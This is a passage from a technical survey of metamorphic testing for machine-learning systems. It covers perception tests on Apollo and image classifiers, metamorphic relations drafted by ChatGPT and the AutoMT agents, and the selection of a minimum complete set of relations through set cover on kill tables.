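| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

Even 1,000 points are less than 1% of a frame. In one case Apollo stopped detecting three cars after the researchers added 1,000 points, and in another it stopped detecting a pedestrian after they added only ten. The rate rises steeply with the number of points, which would not happen if Apollo's detections just varied from one run to the next. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested further training on altered data.

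The true violation rates for the relation may be higher. If the system stops detecting a pedestrian and starts detecting a car that does not exist, the number of obstacles stays the same and the simplified check passes, although O ⊆ O′ is false.

A one-sided relation needs no λ and tests for the more dangerous error, losing an obstacle when the frame is altered. It doesn't catch the opposite error, so a version of Apollo that found imaginary obstacles in every altered frame would pass, even if the car then braked unnecessarily. Apollo would also pass if it missed the same pedestrian in both frames.

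### Labels that should change when the object goes

An image classifier can give consistent answers while relying on an irrelevant feature. One classifier labelled any animal pictured against a bright background "wolf". A slight blur or rotation leaves the background bright, so the label stays the same and the tester sees no violation.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, looked for this kind of failure with two relations. (Their first author is a different Tian from DeepTest's.)

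- **Object removed:** if the tester covers the object and leaves the background, the label must change, or the network must become less certain of it.
- **Background removed:** if the tester covers the background and leaves the object, the label must stay the same.

For a classifier that chooses one label per picture, they define certainty as

C = min |pₗ − pⱼ| over all other labels j,

where pₗ is the score for the label in question. If "mouse" scores 0.70 and the next label, "keyboard", scores 0.20, the certainty is 0.50. If the scores after the tester covers the mouse are 0.60 and 0.30, the certainty falls to 0.30 and the test passes, even though the network still returns "mouse" for a picture without one. The relation requires a change, but a very small one will do.

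The team used the object boundaries supplied with two public photograph collections. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, with a rectangle around the object. The COCO set has 40,504 photographs, usually with several labels each, and an exact outline of every object. The team covered the chosen area with black, then grey, then white, and reported a violation if at least two of the three colours produced one. They tested only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

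| | 18 networks on ImageNet | 3 networks on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, object removed | 0.63% to 2.00% | 4.71% to 5.49% |
| Violations, background removed | 8.79% to 18.83% | 24.38% to 34.91% |
| Genuine on inspection, object removed | 64.1% | 78.2% |
| Genuine on inspection, background removed | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Two graduate students inspected samples of the violations from four of the networks and found that the altered picture often did not match what the relation assumed. Many photographs showed several objects of the same kind, and ImageNet's rectangle marked only one of them. In a picture of a sweet shop, for example, many sweets remained after the tester covered the marked ones, so the network was right to keep its label.

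The students checked the pictures, not why the networks classified them as they did. A network may misclassify a mouse on a plain black background because the image is unlike an ordinary photograph, even if it used the mouse and not the desk to classify the original. The percentages for background removal therefore probably overestimate how often networks rely on the background. The percentages for object removal may be too low, because even a tiny drop in certainty is enough to pass. Tian, Ma and colleagues did not measure how many cases their method misses, since it is hard to establish what a classification was based on.

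The two relations also rank the networks in opposite orders. NASNetLarge, the most accurate on ImageNet, had the lowest violation rate when the researchers removed the background (8.79%) and the highest when they removed the object (2.00%). MobileNet, the least accurate, had the highest rate for the background (18.83%) and the lowest for the object (0.63%). A tester choosing between these two networks would therefore pick a different one depending on which relation they used.

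Some relations for object detection specify the exact change in output. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes tests of software that pools sensor data from several cars. After the tester inserts a vehicle into the scene, the software should detect everything it detected before, plus the new vehicle. At least one car's own detector must also find the inserted vehicle, which guards against inserting a vehicle that no sensor could see.

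### Which errors escape

The output relations can be compared using a program that counts pedestrians and a scene with two of them. The tester can dim the picture and expect the same count, add noise away from the road and expect a count that is no lower, or remove one pedestrian and expect the count to fall by exactly one.

| Fault in the program | Equal count | No fewer | Exactly one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
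| Always returns 0 | holds | holds | violated |
| Always counts one too few | holds | holds | holds |
| Counts one too few in altered scenes only | violated | violated | violated |
| Counts one too many in altered scenes only | violated | holds | violated |

The required change exposes the most faults in this example, but it takes more work. The tester must know where a pedestrian is and remove that person convincingly, and the ImageNet experiment shows how often that goes wrong. The required change also fails to detect a program that always counts one too few.

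Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, give a general rule for which errors escape. Let a be the right answer and e(a) the answer that a faulty program returns. Let φ be the effect that the tester's edit should have on the answer, such as subtracting one. The program's answer after the edit is e(φ(a)), and the relation requires φ(e(a)). An error therefore escapes exactly when

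e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)),

that is, when the order of the error and the edit makes no difference. Subtracting one by mistake and then one on purpose gives the same result in either order, which is why the second row of the table holds throughout. If the answer should not change at all, φ(a) is simply a, and both sides equal e(a). Every error that the program repeats consistently then escapes, whatever its size.

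The rule also helps a tester choose edits that each reveal errors the others miss. Khanbayov and Kurban apply it to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, and ask the models to read values from charts.

| Consistent error | Answer for 40 | Data doubled | 20 added to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 10 too high | 50 | returns 90, should be 100: violated | returns 70, should be 70: holds |
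| Reads 1.5 times too high | 60 | returns 120, should be 120: holds | returns 90, should be 80: violated |

Together, the two edits catch every consistent error of the form αa + β, although each misses one of the errors on its own. Multiplying the data by c leaves a discrepancy of β(1 − c), which is zero only if β = 0. Adding δ leaves a discrepancy of δ(α − 1), which is zero only if α = 1. A program that passes both tests therefore has α = 1 and β = 0, so it reads the chart correctly.

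They tested this on 97 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model had mostly repeated these answers when the researchers redrew the charts in other styles, so a relation that requires unchanged answers had missed all of them. Multiplying the data exposed 57 of the 64 errors to which that edit applied, and adding to the data exposed 48 of 64. Swapping two labels on the chart exposed only 2 of 31, which is expected under the rule if the model consistently confuses those two labels. The edits left 28 of the 97 errors undetected.

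The guarantee assumes that the model makes the same mistake before and after the edit, but real models are less consistent. The tester also needs the data behind the chart to redraw it, though redrawing a chart is easier than redrawing a street scene.

The rule also explains a result that seems to contradict this one. When Xie and colleagues tested older classifiers, permuting the class labels exposed the most faults, while multiplying and adding constants exposed few. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that both findings can be right, because how strong a relation is depends on the kind of error. A ranking of relations based on one set of faults may therefore not hold for another.

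### Hand-written relations in 2025 and 2026

Testers still write relations for driving software by hand, and now combine several kinds of output relation. Liu, Luu and colleagues wrote 75 relations in 18 patterns. Many compare two altered scenes, such as light rain and heavy rain, or a red car ahead and a blue one. Some are directional. For example, if the car ahead is further to the left, the tested car should not steer left towards it.

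They applied the relations to 5,615 pictures and three networks from the Udacity competition, including Chauffeur and Rambo. Chauffeur's average violation rate fell as the threshold rose, from 37.8% at 0.01 to 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. They used 0.02 for their main results, which range from 13.1% to 21.7% for the three networks. They checked that the generated pictures looked reasonably realistic, but they do not report how many violations were false alarms. The results are also weak evidence about the software in current cars, because these networks are about ten years old.

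The paper also leaves unclear whether some of these relations require the output to stay the same or to change. When the car ahead changes colour, the paper describes inconsistent steering as the failure. But the measure it lists for small changes is γ − ½|δ|, where δ is the difference in steering and γ is a constant, and a violation occurs when the measure exceeds the threshold. Read literally, this would penalise a network for steering the same way behind a red car and a blue one. The paper lists the same measure for 53 of the 75 relations. The experiments may well have used the right formula, but a reader can't confirm that from the text.

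Even a clearly worded relation can be doubtful. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a sensible one-sided relation, that a car should slow down when day turns to night. Under another, the steering of a car trying to avoid an obstacle should stay unchanged when the obstacle's speed changes or other road users appear. But a good driver might swerve around a stationary van and only brake behind a moving one, or avoid swerving because a cyclist has appeared alongside, so violating this relation could be the correct response.

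Relations that require equal outputs remain common because they are easy to write. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses six, including rotation, shifting and a reduction in resolution. It applies several to the same picture because a moving robot meets several disturbances at once. The model must return the same objects in the same numbers. A model that always overlooks one kind of object would satisfy all six relations. A large shift could also move an object out of the picture, changing the correct answer.

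*Validating autonomous driving*, a thesis on testing Apollo and driving simulators, finds that metamorphic testing still depends heavily on human knowledge. To reduce the manual work, tools such as *AutoMT* (2025) use language models to draft driving relations from traffic rules.

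## Relations drafted by language models

Much of the knowledge behind a hand-written driving relation is already recorded in a highway code, a manual or a requirements document. A language model can turn such a text into proposed relations within seconds. The procedure usually has four steps.

1. The tester describes the program to the model. The description may be only the program's name and purpose, or it may include requirements, source code, traffic rules or a few example relations.
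2. The model returns relations in ordinary language, such as "reordering the data points should not change the result".
3. The same model or another tool turns each relation into code that creates the follow-up input, runs the program and compares the outputs.
4. An expert, a second language model or an automatic check decides which relations are valid.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies. Many of them test language models, while others use language models to test other software. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "validity bottleneck", in which testers have plenty of relations but can't tell which ones to trust.

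### Nine hundred suggestions from ChatGPT

Zhang, Towey and Pike (2023) ran an early pilot, *Automated metamorphic-relation generation with ChatGPT*, in which they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for relations to test self-driving systems. They judged the relations to be of high quality, based on their own knowledge and on existing relations.

Luu, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?*, got a less favourable result from the newer GPT-4 on nine programs. They first checked that ChatGPT understood what each program did, then requested relations in batches of 20 without showing any examples. The suggestions became repetitive as the list grew, so they kept the first 100 distinct ones for each program. Two experts sorted these 900 into correct, incorrect and unjustifiable, meaning too vague to judge. The experts initially disagreed on 64 and settled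 those by discussion.

| Program | Correct relations out of 100 | Had researchers tested it with relations before? |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 15 | yes |
| Sum of a list | 96 | yes |
| Shortest path | 37 | yes |
| Linear regression | 8 | yes |
| Fourier analysis of a time series | 13 | no |
| Weather forecasting | 0 | no |
| Object detection for a self-driving car | 48 | yes |
| AI home security camera | 2 | no |
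| AI traffic-light control | 3 | no |

Only 222 of the 900 suggestions (25%) were correct. The average for the three AI systems was 17.7%, but it falls to 2.5% without the self-driving car. ChatGPT may have learned from relations already published for car vision. Earlier publications can't be the whole explanation, though, because 85 of ChatGPT's 100 relations for the sine function, the standard textbook example, were wrong.

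For the linear regression program, ChatGPT suggested one usable relation and one that was too vague. Regression finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data points. ChatGPT correctly proposed that reordering the points should leave the line's coefficients unchanged. It also proposed that replacing missing data with a constant "may" affect the coefficients. Every possible output satisfies the second relation, so it can never expose a fault.

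ChatGPT's second suggestion was to alter missing data, and Luu and colleagues repaired it by hand by adding a condition. If the tester puts the replacement value exactly on the fitted line, the coefficients should not change. This can be proved, because the new point adds nothing to the squared error of the fitted line and can't reduce the error of any other line, so the fitted line still has the smallest total. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the line y = 0.5 + 0.5x, and so do the same three points with (3, 2) added.

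### Later comparisons of ChatGPT versions

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between the teams from the two 2023 reports. It first compared the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT using the marking criteria of an earlier study, and GPT-4's relations scored higher.

They then revised the criteria and applied them to relations that GPT-4 wrote for nine systems, three of them based on AI. Both people and a specially configured version of GPT scored these relations. The two sets of scores differed, so a tester can't simply replace the human scorers with GPT. Adding up scores across criteria also has a weakness, because a false relation can make up the lost marks on other criteria. A false relation is worse than none, because it produces false alarms.

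*Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?* (2025) covers 37 programs from earlier metamorphic testing studies. It reports that 29.9% of the relations GPT-3.5 proposed were valid, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4. Valid relations that no earlier study had identified made up 38.6% of all GPT-4's suggestions, so most of its valid relations were new. A new relation isn't necessarily useful, since it may detect only faults that the known relations already catch.

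These versions of ChatGPT are now several generations old. Zheng and colleagues describe better results from prompts that include more knowledge of the program. In one method, the prompt explains the subject matter and tells the model to check its own relations, and experts then give the model corrections. For a program that analyses the safety of a reactor's cooling, this method produced all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

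### From a requirement to runnable code

A company usually wants to test a product that the language model has never read about. Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, therefore gave ChatGPT the product's documents. ChatGPT produced nothing meaningful when they asked for relations in one request, so they divided the task into steps. ChatGPT first summarised the documents, then picked out the sentences about inputs and outputs, and finally rewrote them as relations.

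In a second conversation, the language model turned the relations into code. Shin and colleagues explained to it the syntax of SMRL, a small programming language for relations, and supplied a template, three worked examples and a list of the product's functions. An existing tool turns SMRL code into a runnable Java test.

One of their examples is an online shop whose customers can narrow a search by price, category or brand. ChatGPT proposed the relation that additional filters should "reduce the number of search results or refine them". The code it wrote repeats a search with one more filter and checks whether the results are fewer or more relevant.

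This relation reads well but doesn't test much. If every item in the first list already costs less than £50, adding the filter "under £50" correctly leaves the list unchanged, so the verdict depends on whether the results are "more relevant". ChatGPT called the function moreRelevantResults to decide this, but that function doesn't exist, and a programmer would have to define relevance before writing it. A stricter relation, which can be checked without judging relevance, is that every item in the filtered list must also be in the unfiltered one, provided that both searches return all their matches.

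Shin and colleagues asked engineers at Siemens to rate 50 relations that GPT-4 had drawn from four technical documents, 83 pages in all. The documents covered simulation software for ships, wind turbines, aircraft engines and noise. Three engineers gave 64 ratings, because two of them both rated the 14 relations about noise.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relation is easy to understand | 49 | 12 | 3 |
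| It captures a property worth testing | 41 | 10 | 13 |
| It helps to identify the expected output | 18 | 19 | 27 |

The third statement comes closest to what a test needs, and only 28% of the ratings agreed with it. One engineer explained that most of the relations were correct and useful as reminders of what to test, but too general to turn into a test. The choice of documents may partly explain the low agreement, because Siemens could not share its confidential requirements and chose public material instead.

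In a separate experiment, Shin and colleagues tested only the translation of relations into code. They had GPT-3.5 translate ten relations that people had written to find security holes in web applications, and chose that model because the relations had appeared after its training data ended. One of the researchers checked the resulting code line by line and marked 107 of the 136 lines (79%) as correct.

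The code was further from finished than that percentage suggests. If mistakes fell on lines at random, only about 4% of relations with the average length of 13.6 lines would contain none. Mistakes probably cluster, so the true share of error-free relations may be higher, but most relations would still have needed repair. Ten of the faulty lines had the same small mistake, an "&" where SMRL requires a comma, which a programmer can fix in seconds.

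Other mistakes changed the meaning of the test. In five places, the code should have compared the outputs of the source and follow-up runs, but GPT-3.5 called an invented function that reports whether a user is authorised. If such a function existed and were reliable, the tester could check each request directly and would not need the relation.

### From a traffic rule to an edited picture

For a driving network, the test code also has to change a picture. *AutoMT* describes a tool that automates this with three agents, each a language model with one task.

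The M-Agent writes the relations. The researchers collected 38 traffic rules from the German road code and 72 from the Californian driver's handbook. For each rule, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B draft relations of the form "given a type of road, when the tool makes a certain change, then the car should behave in a certain way". The drafts must use terms from a vocabulary that a language model extracted from the rules and two driving experts then pruned. GPT-4o scores the drafts, and the best one for each rule goes into a database.

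The T-Agent describes the source input, a short sequence of images from a real drive. The F-Agent then finds a relation that fits this input and creates the follow-up input.

1. The rule tells drivers to stop at a steady red light before they enter the crosswalk or intersection.
2. The M-Agent produces this relation: given that the car approaches an intersection, when AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down.
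3. The T-Agent reports the time of day, weather, type of road and nearby objects in the source pictures. AutoMT adds the car's recorded speed and steering angle.
4. The F-Agent searches the database for a relation that matches this description. If several match, it prefers the one it has used least, which limits repetition.
5. One program marks the part of the picture that may change, and an image generator called FLUX.1-Fill paints a red light there. Changes of weather go to a different editor, which alters the whole picture.
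6. A video generator called Vista turns the edited picture into a short sequence, so that the light looks the same in every frame.
7. The driving network predicts a speed for each frame of both sequences. If its median speed for the edited sequence isn't low enough, the test reports a violation. The required drop depends on how much the predictions of the tested networks vary.

In one test with an added red light, the network slowed down, so the relation held. People who watched the result disagreed with this verdict because they expected the car to stop completely. The relation was weaker than the rule it came from, which requires a stop, because AutoMT's vocabulary of expected behaviours includes only slowing down, turning left, turning right and carrying on as before. *AutoMT* attributes the network's behaviour to training data in which cars rarely have a speed of zero.

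Like AutoMT, Zheng and colleagues' tool DILLEMA produces such pictures. It first captions a photograph. A language model then changes a detail of the caption that shouldn't affect the right answer, and an image generator redraws the scene from the new caption while keeping the original layout.

### Were the driving relations valid?

Three experts in metamorphic testing rated whether AutoMT's relations matched the traffic rules they came from. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of the ratings for German rules and 94.4% for Californian rules. These percentages fit 90 ratings per region, which would be 30 relations rated by all three experts, although AutoMT started from 38 German and 72 Californian rules.

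Most of the rejected relations were true in some situations and false in others. One required the car to slow down when AutoMT adds a 50 km/h sign, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40. Another required it to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if it is standing still. AutoMT relies on the matching step to avoid such cases, since the F-Agent has the car's speed and can choose a different relation. This works only if the language model detects the conflict, because the relation doesn't include the condition.

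The main experiment tested six driving networks on 217 short drives from Germany and 167 from California. It compared AutoMT with nine relations that experts had written for earlier studies, and with two simpler uses of GPT-4o. A follow-up input counted as valid if automatic checks found that the road type had not changed, the relation made sense and the intended change was visible. The violation rates in the table are averages over the six networks.

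| Source of the relations | Valid follow-ups, Germany | Valid follow-ups, California | Violations, Germany | Violations, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Nine hand-written relations | 50.4% | 38.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o with traffic rules, no fixed vocabulary | 31.5% | 19.6% | 9.6% | 5.6% |

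The fixed vocabulary seems to matter more than the traffic rules. GPT-4o did worse with the rules than without them because it wrote elaborate scenes that the image editor couldn't produce. Image editing also limited the hand-written relations. Their logic passed every check, but the intended change was visible in only about half of the German pictures.

AutoMT had the highest violation rate for all six networks in both regions. The paper's headline advantage of up to 20.55% is the difference in percentage points between AutoMT and the weakest alternative for one network in Germany. AutoMT's average advantage over the hand-written relations is 7.0 points in Germany and 3.4 in California. Its tests were also more varied, with 46 different changes to the scene against nine, and included collisions and dust storms. The paper doesn't specify whether the violation rates include invalid follow-up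 inputs.

Finding more violations is useful only if they correspond to bad driving. Fifteen licensed drivers watched 118 pairs of valid source and follow-up videos and judged whether the network's response was reasonable. The percentages in the next table are shares of all the cases.

| | Drivers found the response unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
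| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers therefore considered about a third of the violations false alarms, and the relations missed 39% of the responses that the drivers considered unreasonable. In one false alarm, the network kept its speed in falling snow and the drivers thought the road was safe enough. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are a rough standard. If a third of AutoMT's violations in the main experiment were also false alarms, its violation rate would fall to about 13% in Germany and 10% in California. The hand-written relations presumably cause false alarms too, but the drivers did not judge them, so it is unclear how much of AutoMT's advantage is real.

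### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

AutoMT chooses among its drafts with SelfCheckGPT, a method that assumes a statement is probably reliable if several attempts agree on it. GPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions about each draft: whether the traffic rule mentions every part of the draft, whether the rule and the draft support each other, and whether the draft's parts fit together. The relation about the green light passed this check. None of the questions covers whether the car might be standing still, and if all three models overlook this possibility, their drafts will agree.

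Suppose a model drafts 40 valid relations and 60 wrong ones, and a judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The tester receives 36 valid relations and 12 wrong ones. Now suppose the judge makes the same mistake as the drafting model on half of the wrong relations and accepts all 30 of them. If it still accepts 20% of the other 30, the tester receives 36 valid relations and 36 wrong ones. Asking the same judge again won't remove the 30 that come from the shared mistake.

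In AutoMT, GPT-4o wrote one of the three drafts, judged all three, and was used again in the automatic checks on the follow-up inputs. Zheng and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write and to judge, since models with similar training data may share errors. They also recommend checks that don't involve a language model, such as comparing a relation with existing tests or known constraints.

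*MR-COUPLER* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for ordinary Java programs. It looks for pairs of related functions, such as one that encrypts a text and one that decrypts it. A language model then writes a test, in this case that decrypting an encrypted text should return the original. The tool runs each test with many inputs on the program and on mutants of it, and rejects the test if the program passes it less often than the mutants do. It reduced false alarms by 36.56% compared with other methods, and its tests found 22 of 50 real bugs.

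The same filter could reject good relations for a neural network. Suppose a working classifier gives the same label to 95% of pictures after they are slightly darkened, while a badly damaged mutant labels every picture "mug". The mutant always satisfies the relation, so the original has the lower pass rate and the filter rejects the relation. A tester could avoid this by first removing mutants whose accuracy has collapsed, but the filter would still use the original as its standard, as GenMorph does.

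### Relations built from algebra

A relation that follows from a proof doesn't need such a judge. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes constructing relations from a program's mathematical structure instead of collecting plausible ones. An expert writes down the operations that the program's mathematics allows, such as rotating the input, and the laws they obey. The framework sorts these into eight kinds of structure, including symmetry, order and time reversal, and an algorithm then derives families of relations from them.

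One of its three application areas is equivariant machine learning, which concerns networks whose design guarantees a certain response to a transformation. For example, a network that predicts a molecule's energy may use only the distances between atoms. If one atom is at (0, 0) and another at (3, 4), they are 5 units apart. A quarter turn moves the second atom to (−4, 3), still 5 units from the first. Rotation preserves every distance, so the predicted energy must stay the same whatever weights the network has learned. A violation larger than rounding error would mean that the code doesn't implement the design.

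The framework therefore applies to learned models, but only for properties that the developers built in. It can't derive the relation that a mug should still be classified as a mug in dim light. Li and colleagues also say that its scope excludes reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers.

The framework still depends on the expert, since a wrong starting law leads to wrong relations. It also can't derive every useful relation. Li and colleagues found two in reactor physics that it can't derive, one of which is that the combined effect of two groups of control rods differs from the sum of their separate effects.

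The evidence that these relations find more faults is weak. In a direct comparison, they did worse than relations evolved by GenMorph on the problems where both methods applied, and a trial with real machine-learning faults included only five such faults. More promisingly, the algebra correctly predicted, before any test ran, that one family of relations would miss a certain class of mutants. A tester can use such a prediction to choose a second relation that catches the missed faults. This is harder with a language model's list, which doesn't indicate which faults each relation will miss.

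## How few relations are enough: the minimum-subset problem

A tester can collect dozens of relations from proofs, knowledge of the task and a language model's suggestions. Many of them will detect the same faults, and running them all is wasteful if some require days of training. The tester can use a kill table to look for the smallest subset that detects every mutant the whole collection detects.

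*Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as finding the smallest complete subset of metamorphic relations (MRs). A subset is complete if it kills every mutant that at least one relation in the full set kills. This definition ignores mutants that survive every relation, so a complete subset can still miss many faults.

### Three relations for the ResNet

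The kill table Dwarakanath and colleagues published for their ResNet is small enough that the minimum subset can be found by hand. Eight of the 16 mutants survived all four relations, so the subset only has to kill the other eight.

| Mutants | Relations that kill them |
|---|---|
| c29, c31, c32 | turning the images |
| c43, c44 | turning the images, reordering colours |
| c49 | turning the images, reordering colours, scaling |
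| c50 | scaling, normalising |
| c221 | reordering colours |

Turning the images kills six of the eight mutants on its own, and the subset must include it because no other relation kills c29. The subset must also include reordering colours, the only relation that kills c221. Only scaling and normalising kill c50. The smallest complete subset therefore has three relations, and the tester can choose between scaling and normalising for the third.

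The next table shows what the tester loses by dropping one relation and keeping the other three.

| Relation dropped | Mutants still killed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Turning the images | 5 |
| Reordering colours | 7 |
| Scaling | 8 |
| Normalising | 8 |

If the tester keeps only one of scaling and normalising, scaling is the better choice. It kills c49 as well as c50, and it is the only one of the three ways to detect c49 that takes seconds.

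Two of the three places each depend on a single mutant. Without c221 in the table, turning and scaling would have been enough, and without c50, turning and reordering colours would have been. The threshold for a violation matters less here. Raising it from 9 to 10 would leave the smallest subsets unchanged, although turning would then kill only three mutants, the same number as reordering colours.

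### Set cover and the greedy algorithm

Finding the smallest complete subset of relations is a form of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Here the elements are the mutants, and each relation is the set of mutants it kills. Any set-cover problem can also be written as a kill table, with one mutant per element and one relation per set, so the two problems are equally hard. Set cover is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The number of possible subsets grows from 16 for four relations to about a trillion for 40.

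A tester can often shrink the problem first by removing redundant requirements. Every relation that kills c29 also kills c43, c44 and c49, so any subset that kills c29 also kills the other three, and the tester can cross them off. Li and colleagues prove that such removals never change the answer. In the ResNet table, three requirements remain: turning, reordering colours, and either scaling or normalising. If n relations and τ requirements remain, an exact method needs roughly n · 2^τ steps, which is 32 for the ResNet.

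For larger tables, a simple approximate method is the greedy algorithm, a version of which ur Rehman and Izurieta used for their pneumonia detectors. At each step, it adds the relation that kills the most remaining mutants. On the ResNet table, it starts with turning, which leaves c50 and c221. Each of the other relations kills one of these two, so the algorithm finishes with three relations, which is the minimum.

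It doesn't always find the minimum. Suppose three relations kill six mutants as follows.

| Relation | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 |

The greedy algorithm chooses A first because it kills four mutants, and then needs B for mutant 3 and C for mutant 6. But B and C kill all six without A. Checking for subsumption, where one relation makes another redundant, would also miss this smaller set, because neither B nor C alone kills every mutant that A kills.

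The greedy algorithm never chooses more than 1 + ln q times as many relations as necessary, where q is the number of mutants to cover. Suppose the smallest complete subset has k relations, and u mutants remain to be covered. Those k relations together kill all u mutants, so at least one of them kills u/k or more. The greedy algorithm chooses a relation that kills at least that many, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the remaining mutants. After t steps, fewer than q · e^(−t/k) mutants remain. When t reaches k · ln q, fewer than one mutant remains, so all of them are covered.

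The guarantee is loose for a typical kill table. For 1,000 mutants, 1 + ln q is 7.9, so if three relations were enough, the guarantee would only limit the choice to 23 or fewer. No fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result in every case unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

For an exact answer, the tester can write the problem as an integer program and give it to standard optimisation software. Each relation r gets a variable xᵣ, which is 1 if the tester keeps the relation and 0 if not. The program is

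minimise Σᵣ xᵣ, subject to Σᵣ d(r, j) · xᵣ ≥ 1 for every mutant j that some relation kills.

Each constraint requires the subset to include at least one relation that kills a particular mutant. For c50 in the ResNet table, the constraint is x(scaling) + x(normalising) ≥ 1. Solving can still be slow in the worst case, so Li and colleagues limit each problem to an hour. They also specify two independent solvers, so that a disagreement would reveal an error or an unfinished search.

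### Counting training runs instead of relations

The smallest subset doesn't necessarily need the least compute. Turning the images and reordering colours require new networks, while scaling and normalising only need the network the tester already has. Multiplying each xᵣ in the integer program's objective by the compute its relation needs makes the program minimise total compute instead of the number of relations.

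For the ResNet, the complete subset that takes the least time still includes both of the slow relations, since no other relation kills c29 or c221. Running time matters more to a tester who doesn't have time for complete coverage. Reordering colours takes six training runs and turning the images takes eight, but the two share the run on the original images. The table assumes 10 hours per run, as in the experiment.

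| Relations used | Mutants killed, out of 8 | Training runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 2 | 1 | 10 hours |
| Scaling, reordering colours | 5 | 6 | 60 hours |
| Scaling, turning | 7 | 8 | 80 hours |
| Scaling, turning, reordering colours | 8 | 13 | 130 hours |

A tester with three days could use only scaling and reordering colours, even though turning kills more mutants. One with four days could kill seven of the eight. Killing the last mutant, c221, takes another 50 hours, which may not be worthwhile. Its spread was infinite, so the loss of at least one network must have become infinite, and a tester would notice that without comparing any runs. The infinite loss apparently occurred only in networks trained on reordered colours, but different random starting weights might also have produced it.

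These savings must also make up for the time spent building the kill table. Running both retraining relations on all 16 mutants takes 208 training runs, or about 87 days. From this, the tester learns that normalising is unnecessary, which saves a few seconds per test. Building a table is worthwhile only if the result also applies to later versions of the program or to similar programs.

*Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (2024) also considers it too resource-intensive to rank relations by the faults they detect, and proposes ranking them by how differently the program executes on the source and follow-up inputs. This detected up to 31% more faults than ranking by code coverage, but for most neural networks these differences in execution are close to zero.

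### When one mutant can stand in for a class

Another way to save time is to test fewer mutants. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) describes DeepMaacc, a tool that groups similar mutants of a neural network and tests one from each group. If the tests kill that mutant, the tool records the whole group as killed. This is reasonable for estimating how many mutants a set of tests kills, but it can mislead a tester who uses the results to decide which relations to keep.

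Li and colleagues work out exactly when representatives are safe. For each mutant, there must be a representative such that every relation that kills the representative also kills the mutant. Any subset of relations that kills all the representatives will then kill all the mutants.

Suppose that three mutants from the ResNet table, c29, c43 and c221, belonged to the same class and the tester kept only c29.

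| Mutant | Killed by | Does its list contain c29's list? |
|---|---|---|
| c29 (representative) | turning | yes |
| c43 | turning, reordering colours | yes |
| c221 | reordering colours | no |

The tester has to choose turning to kill c29. Turning also kills c43 but not c221, so the tester never learns that reordering colours was necessary. Keeping c43 as the representative would be worse, because either relation kills it. The tester would then miss c221 by choosing turning, or c29 by choosing reordering colours.

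The condition is also necessary. Suppose some mutant's list contains no representative's complete list. Then each representative has at least one relation that kills it but doesn't kill this mutant. A tester who picked only those relations would kill every representative and still miss the mutant.

The number of missing relations can be arbitrarily large. If a class has 20 mutants and a different relation kills each one, a single relation is enough to kill the representative, but the tester needs all 20 to kill every mutant. Conversely, one relation may kill every mutant in 20 classes. The number of fault classes therefore doesn't determine how many relations a tester should keep.

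Failing the condition doesn't always make the subset larger. If relations a and b each kill the representative, and a and c each kill another mutant, then a alone kills both. But a tester who sees only the representative could equally choose b and miss the other mutant.

Li and colleagues looked for both situations in scientific software, including simulations of nuclear reactors and fluid flow. In ten cases with labelled fault classes, representatives were safe in two and unsafe in seven. The tenth looked safe in a summary but failed the stricter check, so they did not count it as evidence of safety. They chose the cases to cover different kinds of program rather than at random, so we can't use seven out of ten to estimate how often representatives fail in general.

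The paper's most striking case is a simulation of a reactor pin cell, meaning one fuel rod and its surroundings. The simulation has nine fault classes, but the paper reports that a complete subset needs 19 relations. These figures seem to contain a mistake, because the paper also gives the case a "fault-signature rank" of 13, which it defines as the number of requirements left after removing redundant mutants. One relation per requirement is always enough, so the minimum can't exceed 13. Even 13 would be more than nine, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

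Other results from the same paper show that the number of faults is a poor guide to how many relations are needed. A group of Python programs for scientific calculations had six mutants and needed two relations, while OpenBLAS, a widely used library for matrix calculations, had seven detectable faults and needed five.

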